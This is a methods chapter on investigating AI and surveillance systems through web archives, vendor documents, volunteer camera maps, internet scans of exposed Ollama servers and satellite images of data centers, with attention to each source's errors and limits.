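A missing capture is weak evidence that a page never existed. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of webpages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and that about a quarter of the pages it sampled from across the decade had disappeared. The Internet Archive estimates that it has saved only about 15 percent of those lost pages. Owners can also ask it to remove captures of their sites, so a page that an investigator saw in the archive last year may now be gone.

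### Altered captures

In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner, in *Rewriting History*, showed that outsiders could change how archived pages appeared in the Wayback Machine. They found three kinds of weakness:

- Some archived pages still loaded material from the live web, so the current owner of a live address could insert new content.
- The archive served pages from unrelated websites under its own address, which removed a barrier that browsers normally keep between sites.
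- When the archive had failed to save part of a page, an attacker could supply a replacement.

To demonstrate the problem, the researchers bought an abandoned domain that Reuters had used on its website in 2011. They could then replace text and images in an archived copy of the Reuters homepage for everyone who opened it. They turned off the alteration after confirming that it worked.

Most of the attacks changed what users saw but not the archive's stored files. Usually, only the owner of a particular domain could carry one out. The Internet Archive soon began instructing browsers not to load live material into archived pages, which blocked many attacks of the first kind. It also began showing when it captured each part of a page, so that an expert can spot an image newer than the text around it. When the researchers described the Archive's response, it was still considering the defences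 they had proposed against the other two weaknesses.

Investigators of vendors have more reason to worry about tampering by a website's owner than by an outsider. Kirchner and colleagues tested eight archives using their own websites. They could recognise all eight archives' crawlers and send them different content from what human visitors would see. In seven, they could also keep changing the archived page after its capture. Perma.cc, an archive run by Harvard's library, has since patched its software, and the Internet Archive has acknowledged the findings. Only Archive.Today, which discards a page's scripts, prevented later changes, but its operator is anonymous.

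An archive's operator could also alter the record. *Difficulties in timestamping archived web pages* (2017) describes how a private archive's copy of a NASA page on carbon dioxide changed between July and October 2017. Matching captures in two independently run archives are therefore better evidence than a single capture, particularly if they predate any controversy over the page.

### Websites that block archives

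Website owners can try to keep archives out, usually with robots.txt, a file they use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of a site. They can also refuse a crawler's requests outright, which is known as hard blocking.

Many news publishers have recently blocked or limited the Internet Archive's access to their sites, out of concern that AI companies would copy their articles from the archive. The New York Times confirmed that it was hard blocking the Archive, and it added one of the Archive's crawlers to its robots.txt file at the end of 2025, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Guardian has limited access to its articles but leaves its regional homepages and topic pages available. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) also lists the Financial Times, and The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*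 lists CNN. The Atlantic's chief executive has explained its block in a video. heise's *Fighting AI training* also lists Le Monde, El País and Reddit.

In *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, Deck and Tameez (2026) counted 241 news sites that disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive in January 2026, and 382 in May. Of the 382, 342 were local, many of them owned by five large US chains: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The increase may overstate how many sites changed their policy, because Deck and Tameez also looked for more crawlers and checked additional sites by hand. Some blocks may also have no effect, because the count includes a crawler name that the Archive says it doesn't use.

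No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. But publishers' blocks on the archive do hinder investigators, because a local paper may publish the only account of a council meeting about police cameras or a proposed data center.

### Saving a copy before asking

Because archives have many gaps, investigators need to save their own copies before asking a vendor for comment. Hikvision, Huawei and Dahua all removed material after IPVM contacted them.

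The Berkeley Protocol, the United Nations guide to open-source investigations, recommends that investigators capture a webpage's address, its source code, an image of the whole page with the date and time, and any embedded files. They should then calculate a hash for each file, which is a short string of characters derived from its contents. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash, so anyone can later check that the file is the same. Investigators should also keep a log of who collected the file, when and how, and who has handled it since. They should leave the original untouched and work on a copy.

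A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash, but not that the file was genuine, because a forger can hash a forgery. An independent archive's capture helps show that the file is genuine, since the investigator doesn't control the archive. It is best to hash the downloaded file, because a page can differ slightly each time a web archive rebuilds it.

Investigators also need to keep their own illustrations separate from the evidence. IPVM made a graphic for its 2019 Hikvision story and labelled the graphic as its own. A technology reporter still mistook it for Hikvision's marketing and posted it on Twitter, where users shared it more than 1,000 times. IPVM's claim about the camera was well supported.

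### Exaggerated claims

The main weakness of vendor documents is that companies exaggerate. In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over a service called "Active Listening". The companies had told advertisers that AI would pick out relevant conversations from smart devices and use them to target local consumers. According to the FTC, they had no such tool and collected no voice data. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) explains that they bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the firms agreed to pay $930,000, including $880,000 from Cox, and that the FTC finalized the settlement in August.

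An investigator who found the companies' slides could easily have reported a secret eavesdropping network. The slides came from a known company, described a specific capability, and looked like an admission, since most people would object to a company listening to their conversations. Willison (2026), a software developer, suspected in 2024 that the marketing team had invented an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting and then got carried away.

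Lawyers give more weight to a statement against the speaker's interest, because people seldom invent things that harm them. Whether a marketing claim was against the company's interest depends on its intended reader. "Active Listening" sounded sinister to the public but attractive to advertisers, so the claim was in Cox's interest. Hikvision's camera page has the same problem, because Chinese police were potential customers for ethnicity detection. The later admission and the Chengmai contract make the Hikvision case much stronger. Huawei's test report is better evidence than a sales page because the company wrote it as a confidential technical record.

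DLA Piper counts the Cox case as the FTC's thirteenth since 2024 against companies accused of overstating their AI. In some of the others, the product existed but the company exaggerated its quality. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software, lacked evidence for its claims of very high accuracy and zero racial or gender bias. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Hikvision's 90 percent accuracy figure deserves caution too, even if the function was real.

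Claims about partners can be false too. A Hikvision brochure that Big Brother Watch found in the UK advertised software for profiling faces by race and ethnicity and named the company FaiceTech. According to ForkLog, FaiceTech denied any cooperation and said Hikvision had published the brochure without its consent. Hikvision removed the reference after journalists asked about it, so a deletion does not prove the deleted claim was true. Even an investor prospectus can be wrong. IPVM found that Megvii's prospectus listed a Schneider Electric executive as a member of its AI ethics committee, but the executive said he had declined to join.

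A marketing claim is strongest when it names a customer, a product and a use, and when the customer or its records confirm it. Innefu's account of its sale to Delhi Police meets that standard. Its statement that "multiple Law Enforcement Agencies across Asia" use its products gives an investigator almost nothing to check. A customer's name is more reliable if the vendor gives it to someone who could easily verify it. When Meltwater, a media-monitoring company, pitched its software to the police in Calgary, Canada, it named the Edmonton and Saskatoon forces among its clients. Calgary police could have phoned either force to check, so a false claim would have been risky.

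Investigators can also read too much into an advertised capability. Drug Data Decoded's *Calgary police "image recognition" by Hootsuite identifies individuals in photos & videos* concluded from the same documents that Calgary's police were paying for face recognition, because Meltwater and another supplier, Talkwalker, advertised "image recognition" that could identify people, and Talkwalker's software could recognise a celebrity. Software that recognises celebrities for advertisers may be unable to identify an ordinary person in a crowd, and the police may never have used the feature. The force did not reply when the site asked whether it was running face recognition on social media posts.

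## Mapping devices with volunteers and internet scans

Contracts and brochures rarely give a camera's exact location or a server's internet address. Investigators can find devices directly by having people examine streets, or by running a program that contacts machines on the internet and records which ones respond. Both methods find hardware or running programs, but investigators still have to infer what AI they serve.

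### Counting New York's cameras

Amnesty International's *How We Enrolled Seven Thousand Volunteers to Generate Data* explains why the group decided to map the cameras that could supply images to the NYPD's face recognition software. The NYPD had refused its 2020 request for records, so it could not track the software itself. The project, Decode Surveillance NYC, began in May 2021. Over ten weeks, more than 7,000 volunteers around the world searched photographs of the city for cameras.

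Earlier surveys had sent people out on foot, but Amnesty used Google Street View. It paid for access through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. To stay within its budget, it covered only traffic intersections, where one camera can watch several streets. It listed more than 45,000 intersections using OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, and left out expressways.

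For each intersection, the platform requested the nearest outdoor panorama within 13 meters and showed the same one to every volunteer. Volunteers could turn, look up and zoom in. They clicked on each camera they saw and recorded whether it was on a building, a pole (including streetlights and traffic signals) or something else. For pole cameras, they also recorded the camera's shape, such as a dome. Photographs seldom show who owns a camera, so Amnesty treated pole cameras as probably public and building cameras as probably private. Amnesty was most interested in domes on poles, which were likely to be the NYPD's "Argus" cameras.

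Amnesty International's *Decode Surveillance NYC Methodology* (2022) reports a final count of 25,536 cameras at 43,406 intersections. Of these cameras, 22,133 were on buildings and 3,317 were on poles, including 2,266 domes. About a third of the intersections had a camera, but fewer than 6 percent had one on a pole.

Publicity about the camera counts blurred the difference between public and private cameras. In June 2021, with three of the five boroughs finished, Amnesty International announced that the NYPD "can use more than 15,000 cameras" there to track people with face recognition. In the final data, those boroughs have 16,917 cameras, but only 2,051 are on poles. The announcement is defensible only if it includes footage that the police would have to get from private owners. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *2021 NYC Hikvision Camera Census* (2021) then wrongly described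 the same result as "more than 15,000 NYPD cameras".

The map was also out of date when it appeared. A month after the launch, Amnesty found that 82 percent of the panoramas were from 2019 and the oldest was from 2007. The map would therefore usually miss cameras installed in 2020 and still include any removed that year. However, comparing old panoramas can help show when a camera was installed. Amnesty used this method to work out that the police had installed one Argus camera between November 2017 and June 2018.

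### Merging three counts

In a pilot with 15 volunteers, the answers varied too much for Amnesty to rely on one person per intersection. It chose three volunteers per intersection, because with more it might not have finished surveying the city. Amnesty recorded the median of the three counts, so if volunteers counted zero, one and five cameras, it recorded one.

If an intersection has one camera and each of three volunteers independently has a 0.8 probability of spotting it, all three miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so at least one spots it 99.2 percent of the time. The median count is one only if at least two volunteers spot it, which has probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Compared with accepting any single sighting, using the median therefore loses almost a tenth of the cameras, but it also removes most false positives. If each volunteer has a 10 percent chance of mistaking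 a particular streetlamp for a camera, at least one will do so 27.1 percent of the time, but two or more will do so only 2.8 percent of the time.

These figures depend on the volunteers making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of cameras are behind trees or too blurred for anyone to recognise, and that everyone spots all the others. Each volunteer still finds 80 percent, but the combined results are very different:

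| Outcome for a real camera | Independent mistakes | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| At least one volunteer spots it | 99.2% | 80% |
| At least two spot it | 89.6% | 80% |
| All three give the same answer | 52% | 100% |

With shared blind spots, extra volunteers add nothing, and the three agree perfectly while missing a fifth of the cameras.

Amnesty's volunteers were likely to miss the same cameras because they all saw the same panorama and had the same instruction not to tag anything they were unsure about. A reviewer found that they sometimes tagged only one of the two cameras on an Argus box, or overlooked a box in full view. They also mistakenly tagged streetlamps, sensors and cell towers as cameras.

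In an early analysis of 18,641 intersections, all three volunteers gave the same count of public cameras about 75 percent of the time. Most intersections had no public cameras, which made agreement easier. Agreement fell as the number of cameras rose, because volunteers had more chances to miss one.

Amnesty then tested the volunteers' accuracy. Three of its most active volunteers recounted 104 intersections, and the project lead settled their disagreements. After weighting the sample to represent the city, Amnesty estimated that the ordinary volunteers' medians had captured 24 to 46 percent of the building cameras in this expert count and 23 to 100 percent of the pole cameras (95 percent intervals). Applied to the whole city, the building-camera range would imply roughly 48,000 to 92,000 building cameras at intersections, rather than 22,133. Amnesty considered publishing a corrected total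 but decided that the correction was too uncertain and would make the study harder to audit. Even the expert count is probably low, because it misses any camera that the photographs don't show.

Averaging the three counts would not have solved the problem, because the averages for pole cameras ranged from 85 to 306 percent of the expert count. Amnesty preferred a method that was likely to undercount, so its totals are useful as minimums but poor as estimates.

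### Cameras and police stops

Amnesty also compared the pole cameras with the NYPD's records of stop-and-frisk, in which officers stop people on the street and sometimes search them. It divided the city into census tracts, small areas with published population figures, and excluded those with 250 residents or fewer. In 2019, tracts with more nearby public cameras per resident had more stops per resident.

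Race could have explained this pattern, so Amnesty added the share of Black and Hispanic residents to its statistical model. Cameras and racial mix were each associated with more stops in both 2019 and 2020. Amnesty also used data from Queens to check whether the relationship between cameras and stops was curved, and whether the Black and Hispanic shares should be modeled separately. Neither change made a significant difference.

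The size of the association is less clear. Amnesty International gives the camera coefficient for Queens as 0.02 in the text, but the printed output of a slightly expanded model has 0.204. In this kind of model, 0.02 would mean about 2 percent more stops for each additional camera per 1,000 residents, and 0.204 would mean about 23 percent more. The 0.02 is probably a misprint, since the other coefficient in the text matches the output. The output also shows that stops varied about three times as much as the model assumes, so the uncertainty is greater than stated. The association in Queens would probably remain after a correction for this.

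None of this shows that cameras cause stops, because the police may put both cameras and officers where they expect crime, and the model did not account for crime rates. The association was strongest for stops over suspected assault, robbery, larceny and weapon possession, which fits that explanation. Amnesty also found no sign that officers in heavily watched areas stopped a larger share of innocent people.

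The evidence that cameras are concentrated in minority neighbourhoods is mixed. Tracts with more Black and Hispanic residents tended to have more public cameras in Brooklyn and Queens but fewer in Manhattan, and the results for the Bronx and Staten Island were not statistically significant.

### Maps that volunteers maintain

Other projects keep adding to their maps for years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the University of Nevada, Reno run the Atlas of Surveillance, a database of the technologies that US police agencies use. In August 2026, it held more than 15,000 entries covering over 6,000 jurisdictions, and more than 2,000 students, journalists and other volunteers had contributed.

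A contributor spends 20 to 30 minutes looking for news articles, press releases or meeting minutes about one assigned agency and technology, such as body cameras in Tulsa. Many assignments start from a commercial database of government purchases. Several student interns and EFF staff then check each entry, according to the Atlas's methodology page. An entry can still be out of date, because an agency may abandon a system without anyone reporting it. Face recognition has been particularly hard to document, since some local governments abruptly suspended or banned it.

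Atlas of Surveillance's *Oklahoma City Police Department* entry, for example, records that the city council approved $37,000 for Clearview AI's face recognition through July 2026. Someone reading it in December 2026 would need a newer document to know whether the police still had the software.

The Atlas doesn't collect the locations of individual cameras and refers people with that information to DeFlock, a map of automated licence-plate readers. Flock Safety, which sells to police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, is the largest supplier of the mapped cameras. Its cameras record plates as well as vehicle features such as dents and roof racks, and its AI software lets customers search for a vehicle by description.

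Will Freeman started DeFlock, a map of license plate readers, after noticing dozens of them over a few days of driving, according to 404 Media's *The Open Source Project DeFlock Is Mapping License Plate Surveillance Cameras*. The map runs on OpenStreetMap. To report a camera, a volunteer adds a point, pastes in a few standard labels and sets the direction the camera faces, as *Flock Hunting* describes.

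DeFlock listed about 16,000 cameras in February 2025 and more than 117,000 in July 2026, according to The Washington Informer's *New Public Map Reveals Scope of America's License Plate Reader Network*. On August 20, 2026, it listed 133,607, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026). The number of people looking for cameras also grew, so this eightfold rise in 18 months doesn't show that the number of cameras on the streets grew eightfold. A rival map, FlockHopper, listed 132,225 cameras in the contiguous United States. The similar total is only weak evidence that the counts are accurate, because both maps depend on public submissions and may have the same gaps.

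About 82 percent of the cameras on DeFlock were Flock's, up from somewhat more than a third in early 2025. Flock has expanded, but its cameras may also be easier to recognise. In May 2026, an OpenStreetMap contributor in California knew what Flock's cameras looked like but asked for help identifying the maker of some shorter, wider ones (Ralphia, 2026, *Flock Cameras and Other ALPRS*).

Removed cameras are another source of error, because they stay on DeFlock until a volunteer notices they are gone. Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that opposes warrantless plate tracking, listed 284 local governments that had dropped plate readers by October 22.

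Some hobbyists look for the cameras' radio signals instead. SimeonOnSecurity's *Flock Finder* describes a small field test in Joplin, Missouri, in which a portable detector found 11 of 12 Flock cameras and reported two false positives. The project's online map doesn't use the tested technique, so it may be less accurate.

On January 30, 2025, Flock's lawyer, Sarah Matz, sent Freeman a cease-and-desist letter demanding that he stop using the name "DeFlock." According to 404 Media's *Flock Threatens Open Source Developer Mapping Its Surveillance Cameras*, Flock alleged trademark dilution, meaning that the name weakened or tarnished its brand, rather than infringement, which would require customers to confuse the two. EFF represented Freeman and rejected the demand two weeks later. Federal dilution law exempts noncommercial use and criticism of the trademark's owner, and DeFlock qualifies on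 both grounds, according to EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* (2025). Freeman kept the name, and the Atlas was still sending people to his site in August 2026.

### How an internet scan works

Every device on the public internet has an IP address, and programs on the device wait for connections at numbered ports. A scanner sends an ordinary connection request to an address and port. If a program is listening, it answers, often with a "banner" that includes the product's name and version. The scanner repeats this for millions of addresses.

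Search engines such as Shodan and Censys store devices' replies to internet scans, along with each device's estimated location. An investigator can then search by manufacturer and city without contacting any of the devices.

Open-source research includes reading a reply that a device sends to everyone, but not guessing a camera's password to watch its video, because that requires unauthorised access. Some AI servers have no password, but sending them a question would still mean using a stranger's computer. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Ollama in the Wild* by requesting only each server's software version and list of models.

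S.T.O.P. used Shodan for its 2021 census and found 16,692 internet-connected Hikvision cameras in New York City. The zip code for Rockefeller Center had 1,972, about five times as many as any other. A cluster that large needs checking in person, because a location estimated from an IP address can be wrong, and many devices can share one wrong location.

S.T.O.P. presents Amnesty's cameras as additional to these, but the two totals could overlap, because most of Amnesty's cameras were on buildings and some of those may have been Hikvision's. S.T.O.P. also estimates that for every camera it mapped, dozens or even hundreds of other camera systems are hidden. A hundred per mapped camera would mean about 1.7 million hidden systems in New York, and S.T.O.P. gives no calculation to support such a figure.

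### Exposed AI servers

Scans can find AI software more directly than they can find AI behind a camera. Ollama is a free program that lets people use their own hardware to run open-weight language models, which anyone can download. When installed directly on a computer, it accepts connections only from that computer by default. But changing one setting, or installing it in a common way with the packaging tool Docker, can open it to the whole internet without a password. Anyone who connects can then see a list of the models it has.

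Two groups published long-running scans in 2026. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys on *Silent Brothers*, and Xu and colleagues at Nankai University in China ran a daily scan.

| | SentinelLABS and Censys | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of study | 293 days | 362 days with data |
| Total found | 175,108 hosts | 152,137 IP addresses |
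| Found only once | 36% | 26.4% (one day only) |
| Found repeatedly | 13% in more than 100 observations | 10.3% on at least 90 days |

Both totals are much larger than the number of servers online at any one time. Xu and colleagues found an average of 13,254 a day and 16,059 on the final day, in February 2026. About 770 addresses appeared each day and a similar number disappeared. Some of the new addresses may belong to computers that had already been counted, because internet providers often change a customer's address. Using "175,000 hosts" as the current number of exposed servers could overstate it by a factor of about ten.

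News coverage can add errors. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the "vast majority" of the servers were in China and, in the same sentence, put China's share at a little over 30 percent.

The daily count also misses some servers because Xu and colleagues checked only port 11434, Ollama's default. Censys' *Ollama Drama* describes an earlier search of all 65,535 ports that found about 10,600 Ollama servers, more than a quarter of them on other ports. If that share still held in February 2026, at least 21,000 servers were online. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on such servers, cites a similar figure of nearly 20,000 from Shodan.

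Some of the servers that scanners find may be honeypots, which security researchers set up to imitate vulnerable servers and record attacks. *OllamaDrama* presents one that imitates Ollama. A convincing honeypot can be miscounted as a real AI server.

Scans are also poor at identifying the operator. An IP address usually leads to the company that owns the network, which may be a cloud provider with thousands of customers. Virginia has 18 percent of the US servers that SentinelLABS found, probably because it has many cloud data centers, but the people running those servers could be anywhere. For 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the method, the researchers could not determine the type of network.

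### What stays behind the firewall

Scanners get no reply from servers behind a firewall, which blocks unwanted connections. They also miss devices on private networks, such as those behind a home router, and servers that ask for a password before revealing what they run. Xu and colleagues searched only IPv4, the older type of internet address, because it has about 4.3 billion addresses, while the newer type, IPv6, has far too many to try them all.

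These gaps make scans least effective against the operators an investigator is most likely to care about. Most camera manufacturers keep their devices off the open internet, so S.T.O.P. could count Hikvision's cameras but not most of its competitors'. An Ollama server stays hidden from scans if its operator keeps the default setting. A search that finds nothing at a police force or company is therefore very weak evidence that the organization has no AI.

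Exposed Ollama servers also reveal little about large-scale AI compute. The model Xu and colleagues found most often, smollm2:135m, is a 271-megabyte download that can run on an ordinary laptop. Companies normally train leading models on clusters in private networks, which internet scanners cannot reach.

### From a device to its use

A device is stronger evidence of AI when it has few other uses. A licence-plate reader is strong evidence because it is built to recognise vehicles automatically, although it may be switched off. An ordinary street camera is weak evidence because cities installed cameras long before face recognition was practical and would still want them without it.

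S.T.O.P. says that every Hikvision camera it found "has the capacity to be paired with facial recognition". This is true but not very informative, since software can analyse footage from any camera if the faces are clear enough. Amnesty tried to estimate how close a person would have to be. It didn't know the specifications of the NYPD's Argus cameras, so it modelled a commercial camera from 2017. Recognition was possible at up to 200 meters with 4K video and software that needed 24 pixels across a face, but only up to 60 meters with HD video and software that needed 40 pixels. Amnesty therefore couldn't be sure where face recognition was possible, and its estimate didn't address whether the police used it there.

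The NYPD used face recognition in 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019, half of them in 2019, according to Amnesty International. This figure is better evidence of use than Amnesty's map, which has locations but no record of use, though in most cases it doesn't show where the police used the software. Together, the figure and the map suggest where the police could have obtained images, but connecting a particular camera to a search would require a case file or a usage log.

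An exposed Ollama server is much better evidence of AI, because Ollama is a program for running AI models. But a model on a server's list may be installed and unused, so SentinelLABS measured how many hosts had a model running at the time of the scan. Hosts on home and telecom networks tended to have more models installed than other hosts but were less likely to be running one. About 5,000 hosts were online 87 percent of the time on average and typically had one or two models running, so they were probably in regular use. A scan doesn't show who was using them or for what.

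SentinelLABS also reports that nearly half of the hosts had "tool-calling capabilities", which it says let them execute code and control other systems. In Ollama, that label means a model can produce requests for outside tools. Someone still has to connect the tools, and the label does not show whether anyone has.

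## Finding data centers in satellite images

Large AI clusters that internet scanners cannot reach are usually in buildings visible from above. Anyone can buy satellite images of these buildings, and some images are free. Investigators use them to look for unannounced sites and to check builders' claims about announced ones. So far, the images have been much more useful for checking claims than for finding sites.

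### What a pixel covers

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that each pixel covers. According to Epoch AI, the cooling towers at Google's Omaha data center have fans 5.5 meters across. At a resolution of 10 meters, a fan fills about a quarter of one pixel and blends into its surroundings. At 50 centimeters, it is 11 pixels wide, and at 30 centimeters, it is about 18.

| Resolution | Source | New images | Price | What an analyst can see |
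|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, a European Union satellite programme | Every 5 days | Free | Cleared land, large buildings, new roofs |
| 50 cm | Commercial sellers such as Airbus and Vantor | To order, or from an archive | About $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer | Substations, generators, cooling towers |
| 30 cm or sharper | Commercial sellers | To order, or from an archive | Within the same range | The small fans on each cooling unit |

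The commercial prices come from the Federation of American Scientists. Planet Labs takes images of intermediate sharpness, covering the Earth's entire land surface every day at 3 meters per pixel, according to *TEMPO* (2025), a study of buildings worldwide.

The phrase "high resolution" means little without a number because sources use it differently. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a training session for the public, applies it to Sentinel-2's 10-meter images, while the Federation reserves it for images sharper than one meter.

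Cost determines how investigators search. At $15 per square kilometer, one set of sharp images of a 2,000-square-kilometer county would cost $30,000. *Space to Policy* (2024), a study that detects brick kilns from space, notes that images at 30 to 50 centimeter resolution are often too expensive for research. Investigators can save money by searching free images first and buying a sharp one only when they have a candidate site. A recent sharp image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth has many free sharp images, but only from certain dates.

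### Cooling units, generators and a substation

From directly above, a data center is a large, pale, flat-roofed rectangle, and so is a warehouse. The equipment around the building is more informative. Epoch AI looks for three features in combination:

- **Cooling units** stand beside the building or on its roof. They are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top, which can look like dark holes.
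- **Backup generators**, usually diesel, are rectangular boxes in a row along the side of the building. They may have visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the electricity grid, usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top.

A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation also distinguishes generators from cooling units by checking for fans, which generators lack.

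A single feature is weak evidence because other buildings have it too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use some of the same cooling equipment. A substation beside a suspected data center may supply neighbouring buildings instead. A factory could have one or two of the three features, so an analyst needs to find all three or explain why one is missing.

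Substations also look different from country to country. In China, operators often put them inside a rectangular building, and the visible clue is the cables coming out of it. In the United Arab Emirates, they may be indoors because of the heat. An analyst who has studied only American sites could easily miss them.

A site with all three features may still not be for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Very large cooling capacity makes AI use more likely, but investigators usually need a document or a company statement to confirm it.

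### The search in Madison County

Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Its researchers read that some were in Madison County, but they had no address.

They first scanned much of the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings' design matched aerial photographs of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, which confirmed that they had found the Amazon site.

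The match is good evidence because Amazon uses a standard design and the researchers already had a confirmed example. The method would work less well for a company's first data center or for a one-off design. The researchers also relied on the news report, without which they would have had no reason to examine Madison County rather than any of the roughly 3,000 other US counties.

Investigators sometimes find sites by accident. Epoch AI's researchers discovered Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio. When they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to look for documents, such as permits, that give a more precise address.

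A developer's drawing can also reveal a data center's location. The Center for Progressive Reform demonstrated this with a proposed data center in North Carolina. The address gave the approximate area, and the drawing showed a highway, a property line at an angle to it, what appeared to be a stream, and a scale. An analyst can use mapping software to stretch such a drawing until its features line up with the map, which is called georeferencing. The aligned drawing shows where each building should appear, so the analyst can compare later satellite images with the plan.

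### Checking a builder's announcements

The Federation of American Scientists checked a company's statements about a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, against satellite images of the site. Khazna, a large data center company in the region, announced the project in October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in total.

| Khazna's statement | What the images show |
|---|---|
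| October 15, 2024: construction has begun | October 14: a perimeter and disturbed ground |
| October 2024: the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | August 22, 2025: the main building is unfinished |
| April 21, 2025: the "steel structures" are complete | April 3: part of the site has no foundations yet |
| April 2025: the first phase will finish in December 2026 | November 13, 2025: the roof is well advanced |

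A free Sentinel-2 image was enough to confirm the first statement. The statement about the steel was probably false. The April image alone leaves some doubt, because Khazna had 18 days to work between the image and the press release. Images from May to August are stronger evidence because they show workers still adding to the foundations and then putting up a metal framework, which was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the Federation found no obvious candidate in the images.

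The revised date is more believable than the original. Data centers typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and December 2026 is 26 months after the announcement.

Ajman also illustrates why sites are hard to find before anyone announces them. An image from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst could not have told from it that a data center was coming.

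### Delays in the United States

Analysts can make similar comparisons for many sites at once. On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times reported that almost 40 percent of US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, a company that sells satellite analysis and says in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* that it tracks more than 2,600 data center projects every week.

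SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* describes how the company estimates when a data center will open. It records when the builder clears the land and when the first structure goes up, then applies the construction times of earlier projects. One building, DC01, was due on June 30, 2026. Land clearing was visible in September 2025 and the first structures in March 2026, but the shell was still unfinished in late April. SynMax's median estimate for its opening was April 20, 2027, almost ten months late. The method can also show that a project is ahead of schedule. SynMax expected another building, due at the end of 2027, to open in May 2027.

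Two of the largest projects in the report were for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, images showed six cleared plots, only one with signs of construction. At a 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, which are all involved in the projects, said work was on schedule.

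The images make it hard to believe that the whole Shackelford campus could open in 2026. The companies' statements could still be true if they were based on a later schedule, and SynMax says companies often change their target dates quietly. But SynMax has an interest in reporting delays, because they help it sell data. In its promotional post, it says the projects "are running behind schedule", which is a stronger claim than "at risk".

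It is also unclear how independent the 40 percent figure is. Tom's Hardware says the satellite estimates were cross-checked against permits, company statements and interviews, but SynMax says its analysis uses no permits or interviews. The Financial Times may have done the cross-checking itself.

Other estimates of delay vary partly because they count different projects. The Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex estimate that 35 to 50 percent of planned AI data centers are behind schedule. Bloomberg reported another widely repeated figure from the research firm Sightline Climate, that half of the capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that figure in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, arguing that Sightline missed much of the construction already under way and counted speculative projects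 that were never likely to open in 2026.

Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, had changed its end-of-2026 forecast for North America by less than 5 percent in six months. The forecast could be this stable even if many projects were late, because the firm leaves out speculative projects and allows extra time for inexperienced builders.

SemiAnalysis also checks for cooling equipment, which can be a better sign of progress than a finished shell. In September 2025, an executive at the company developing a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius said delivery was imminent. The shell of the first building, designed for 50 megawatts, had gone up quickly. But an image from December 15 showed that the cooling units for the second 25 megawatts were still missing, so at most half the building could have been fully running.

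### Automated search

People cannot inspect every large building on Earth, but software can process images of the whole planet. *TEMPO* used a model to estimate the density and height of buildings worldwide for every quarter from early 2018 to mid-2025, processing almost a petabyte (about a million gigabytes) of images from the company Planet. Telling data centers from other buildings is a bigger obstacle to an automated search than the amount of data.

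Brick kilns are an easier target. They average about 150 meters across, or 15 by 15 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. *Space to Policy* labelled kilns in sharp images and transferred the labels to cheaper ones from Planet, at just under 5 meters per pixel. The cheaper images alone were not sharp enough to identify the type of kiln. Data centers could pose a similar problem, because their most distinctive parts are small and their appearance varies by company and country.

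In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program for distinguishing data centers from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every facility above 10 megawatts in the available sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the smallest size the classifier can detect could be anywhere in that range.

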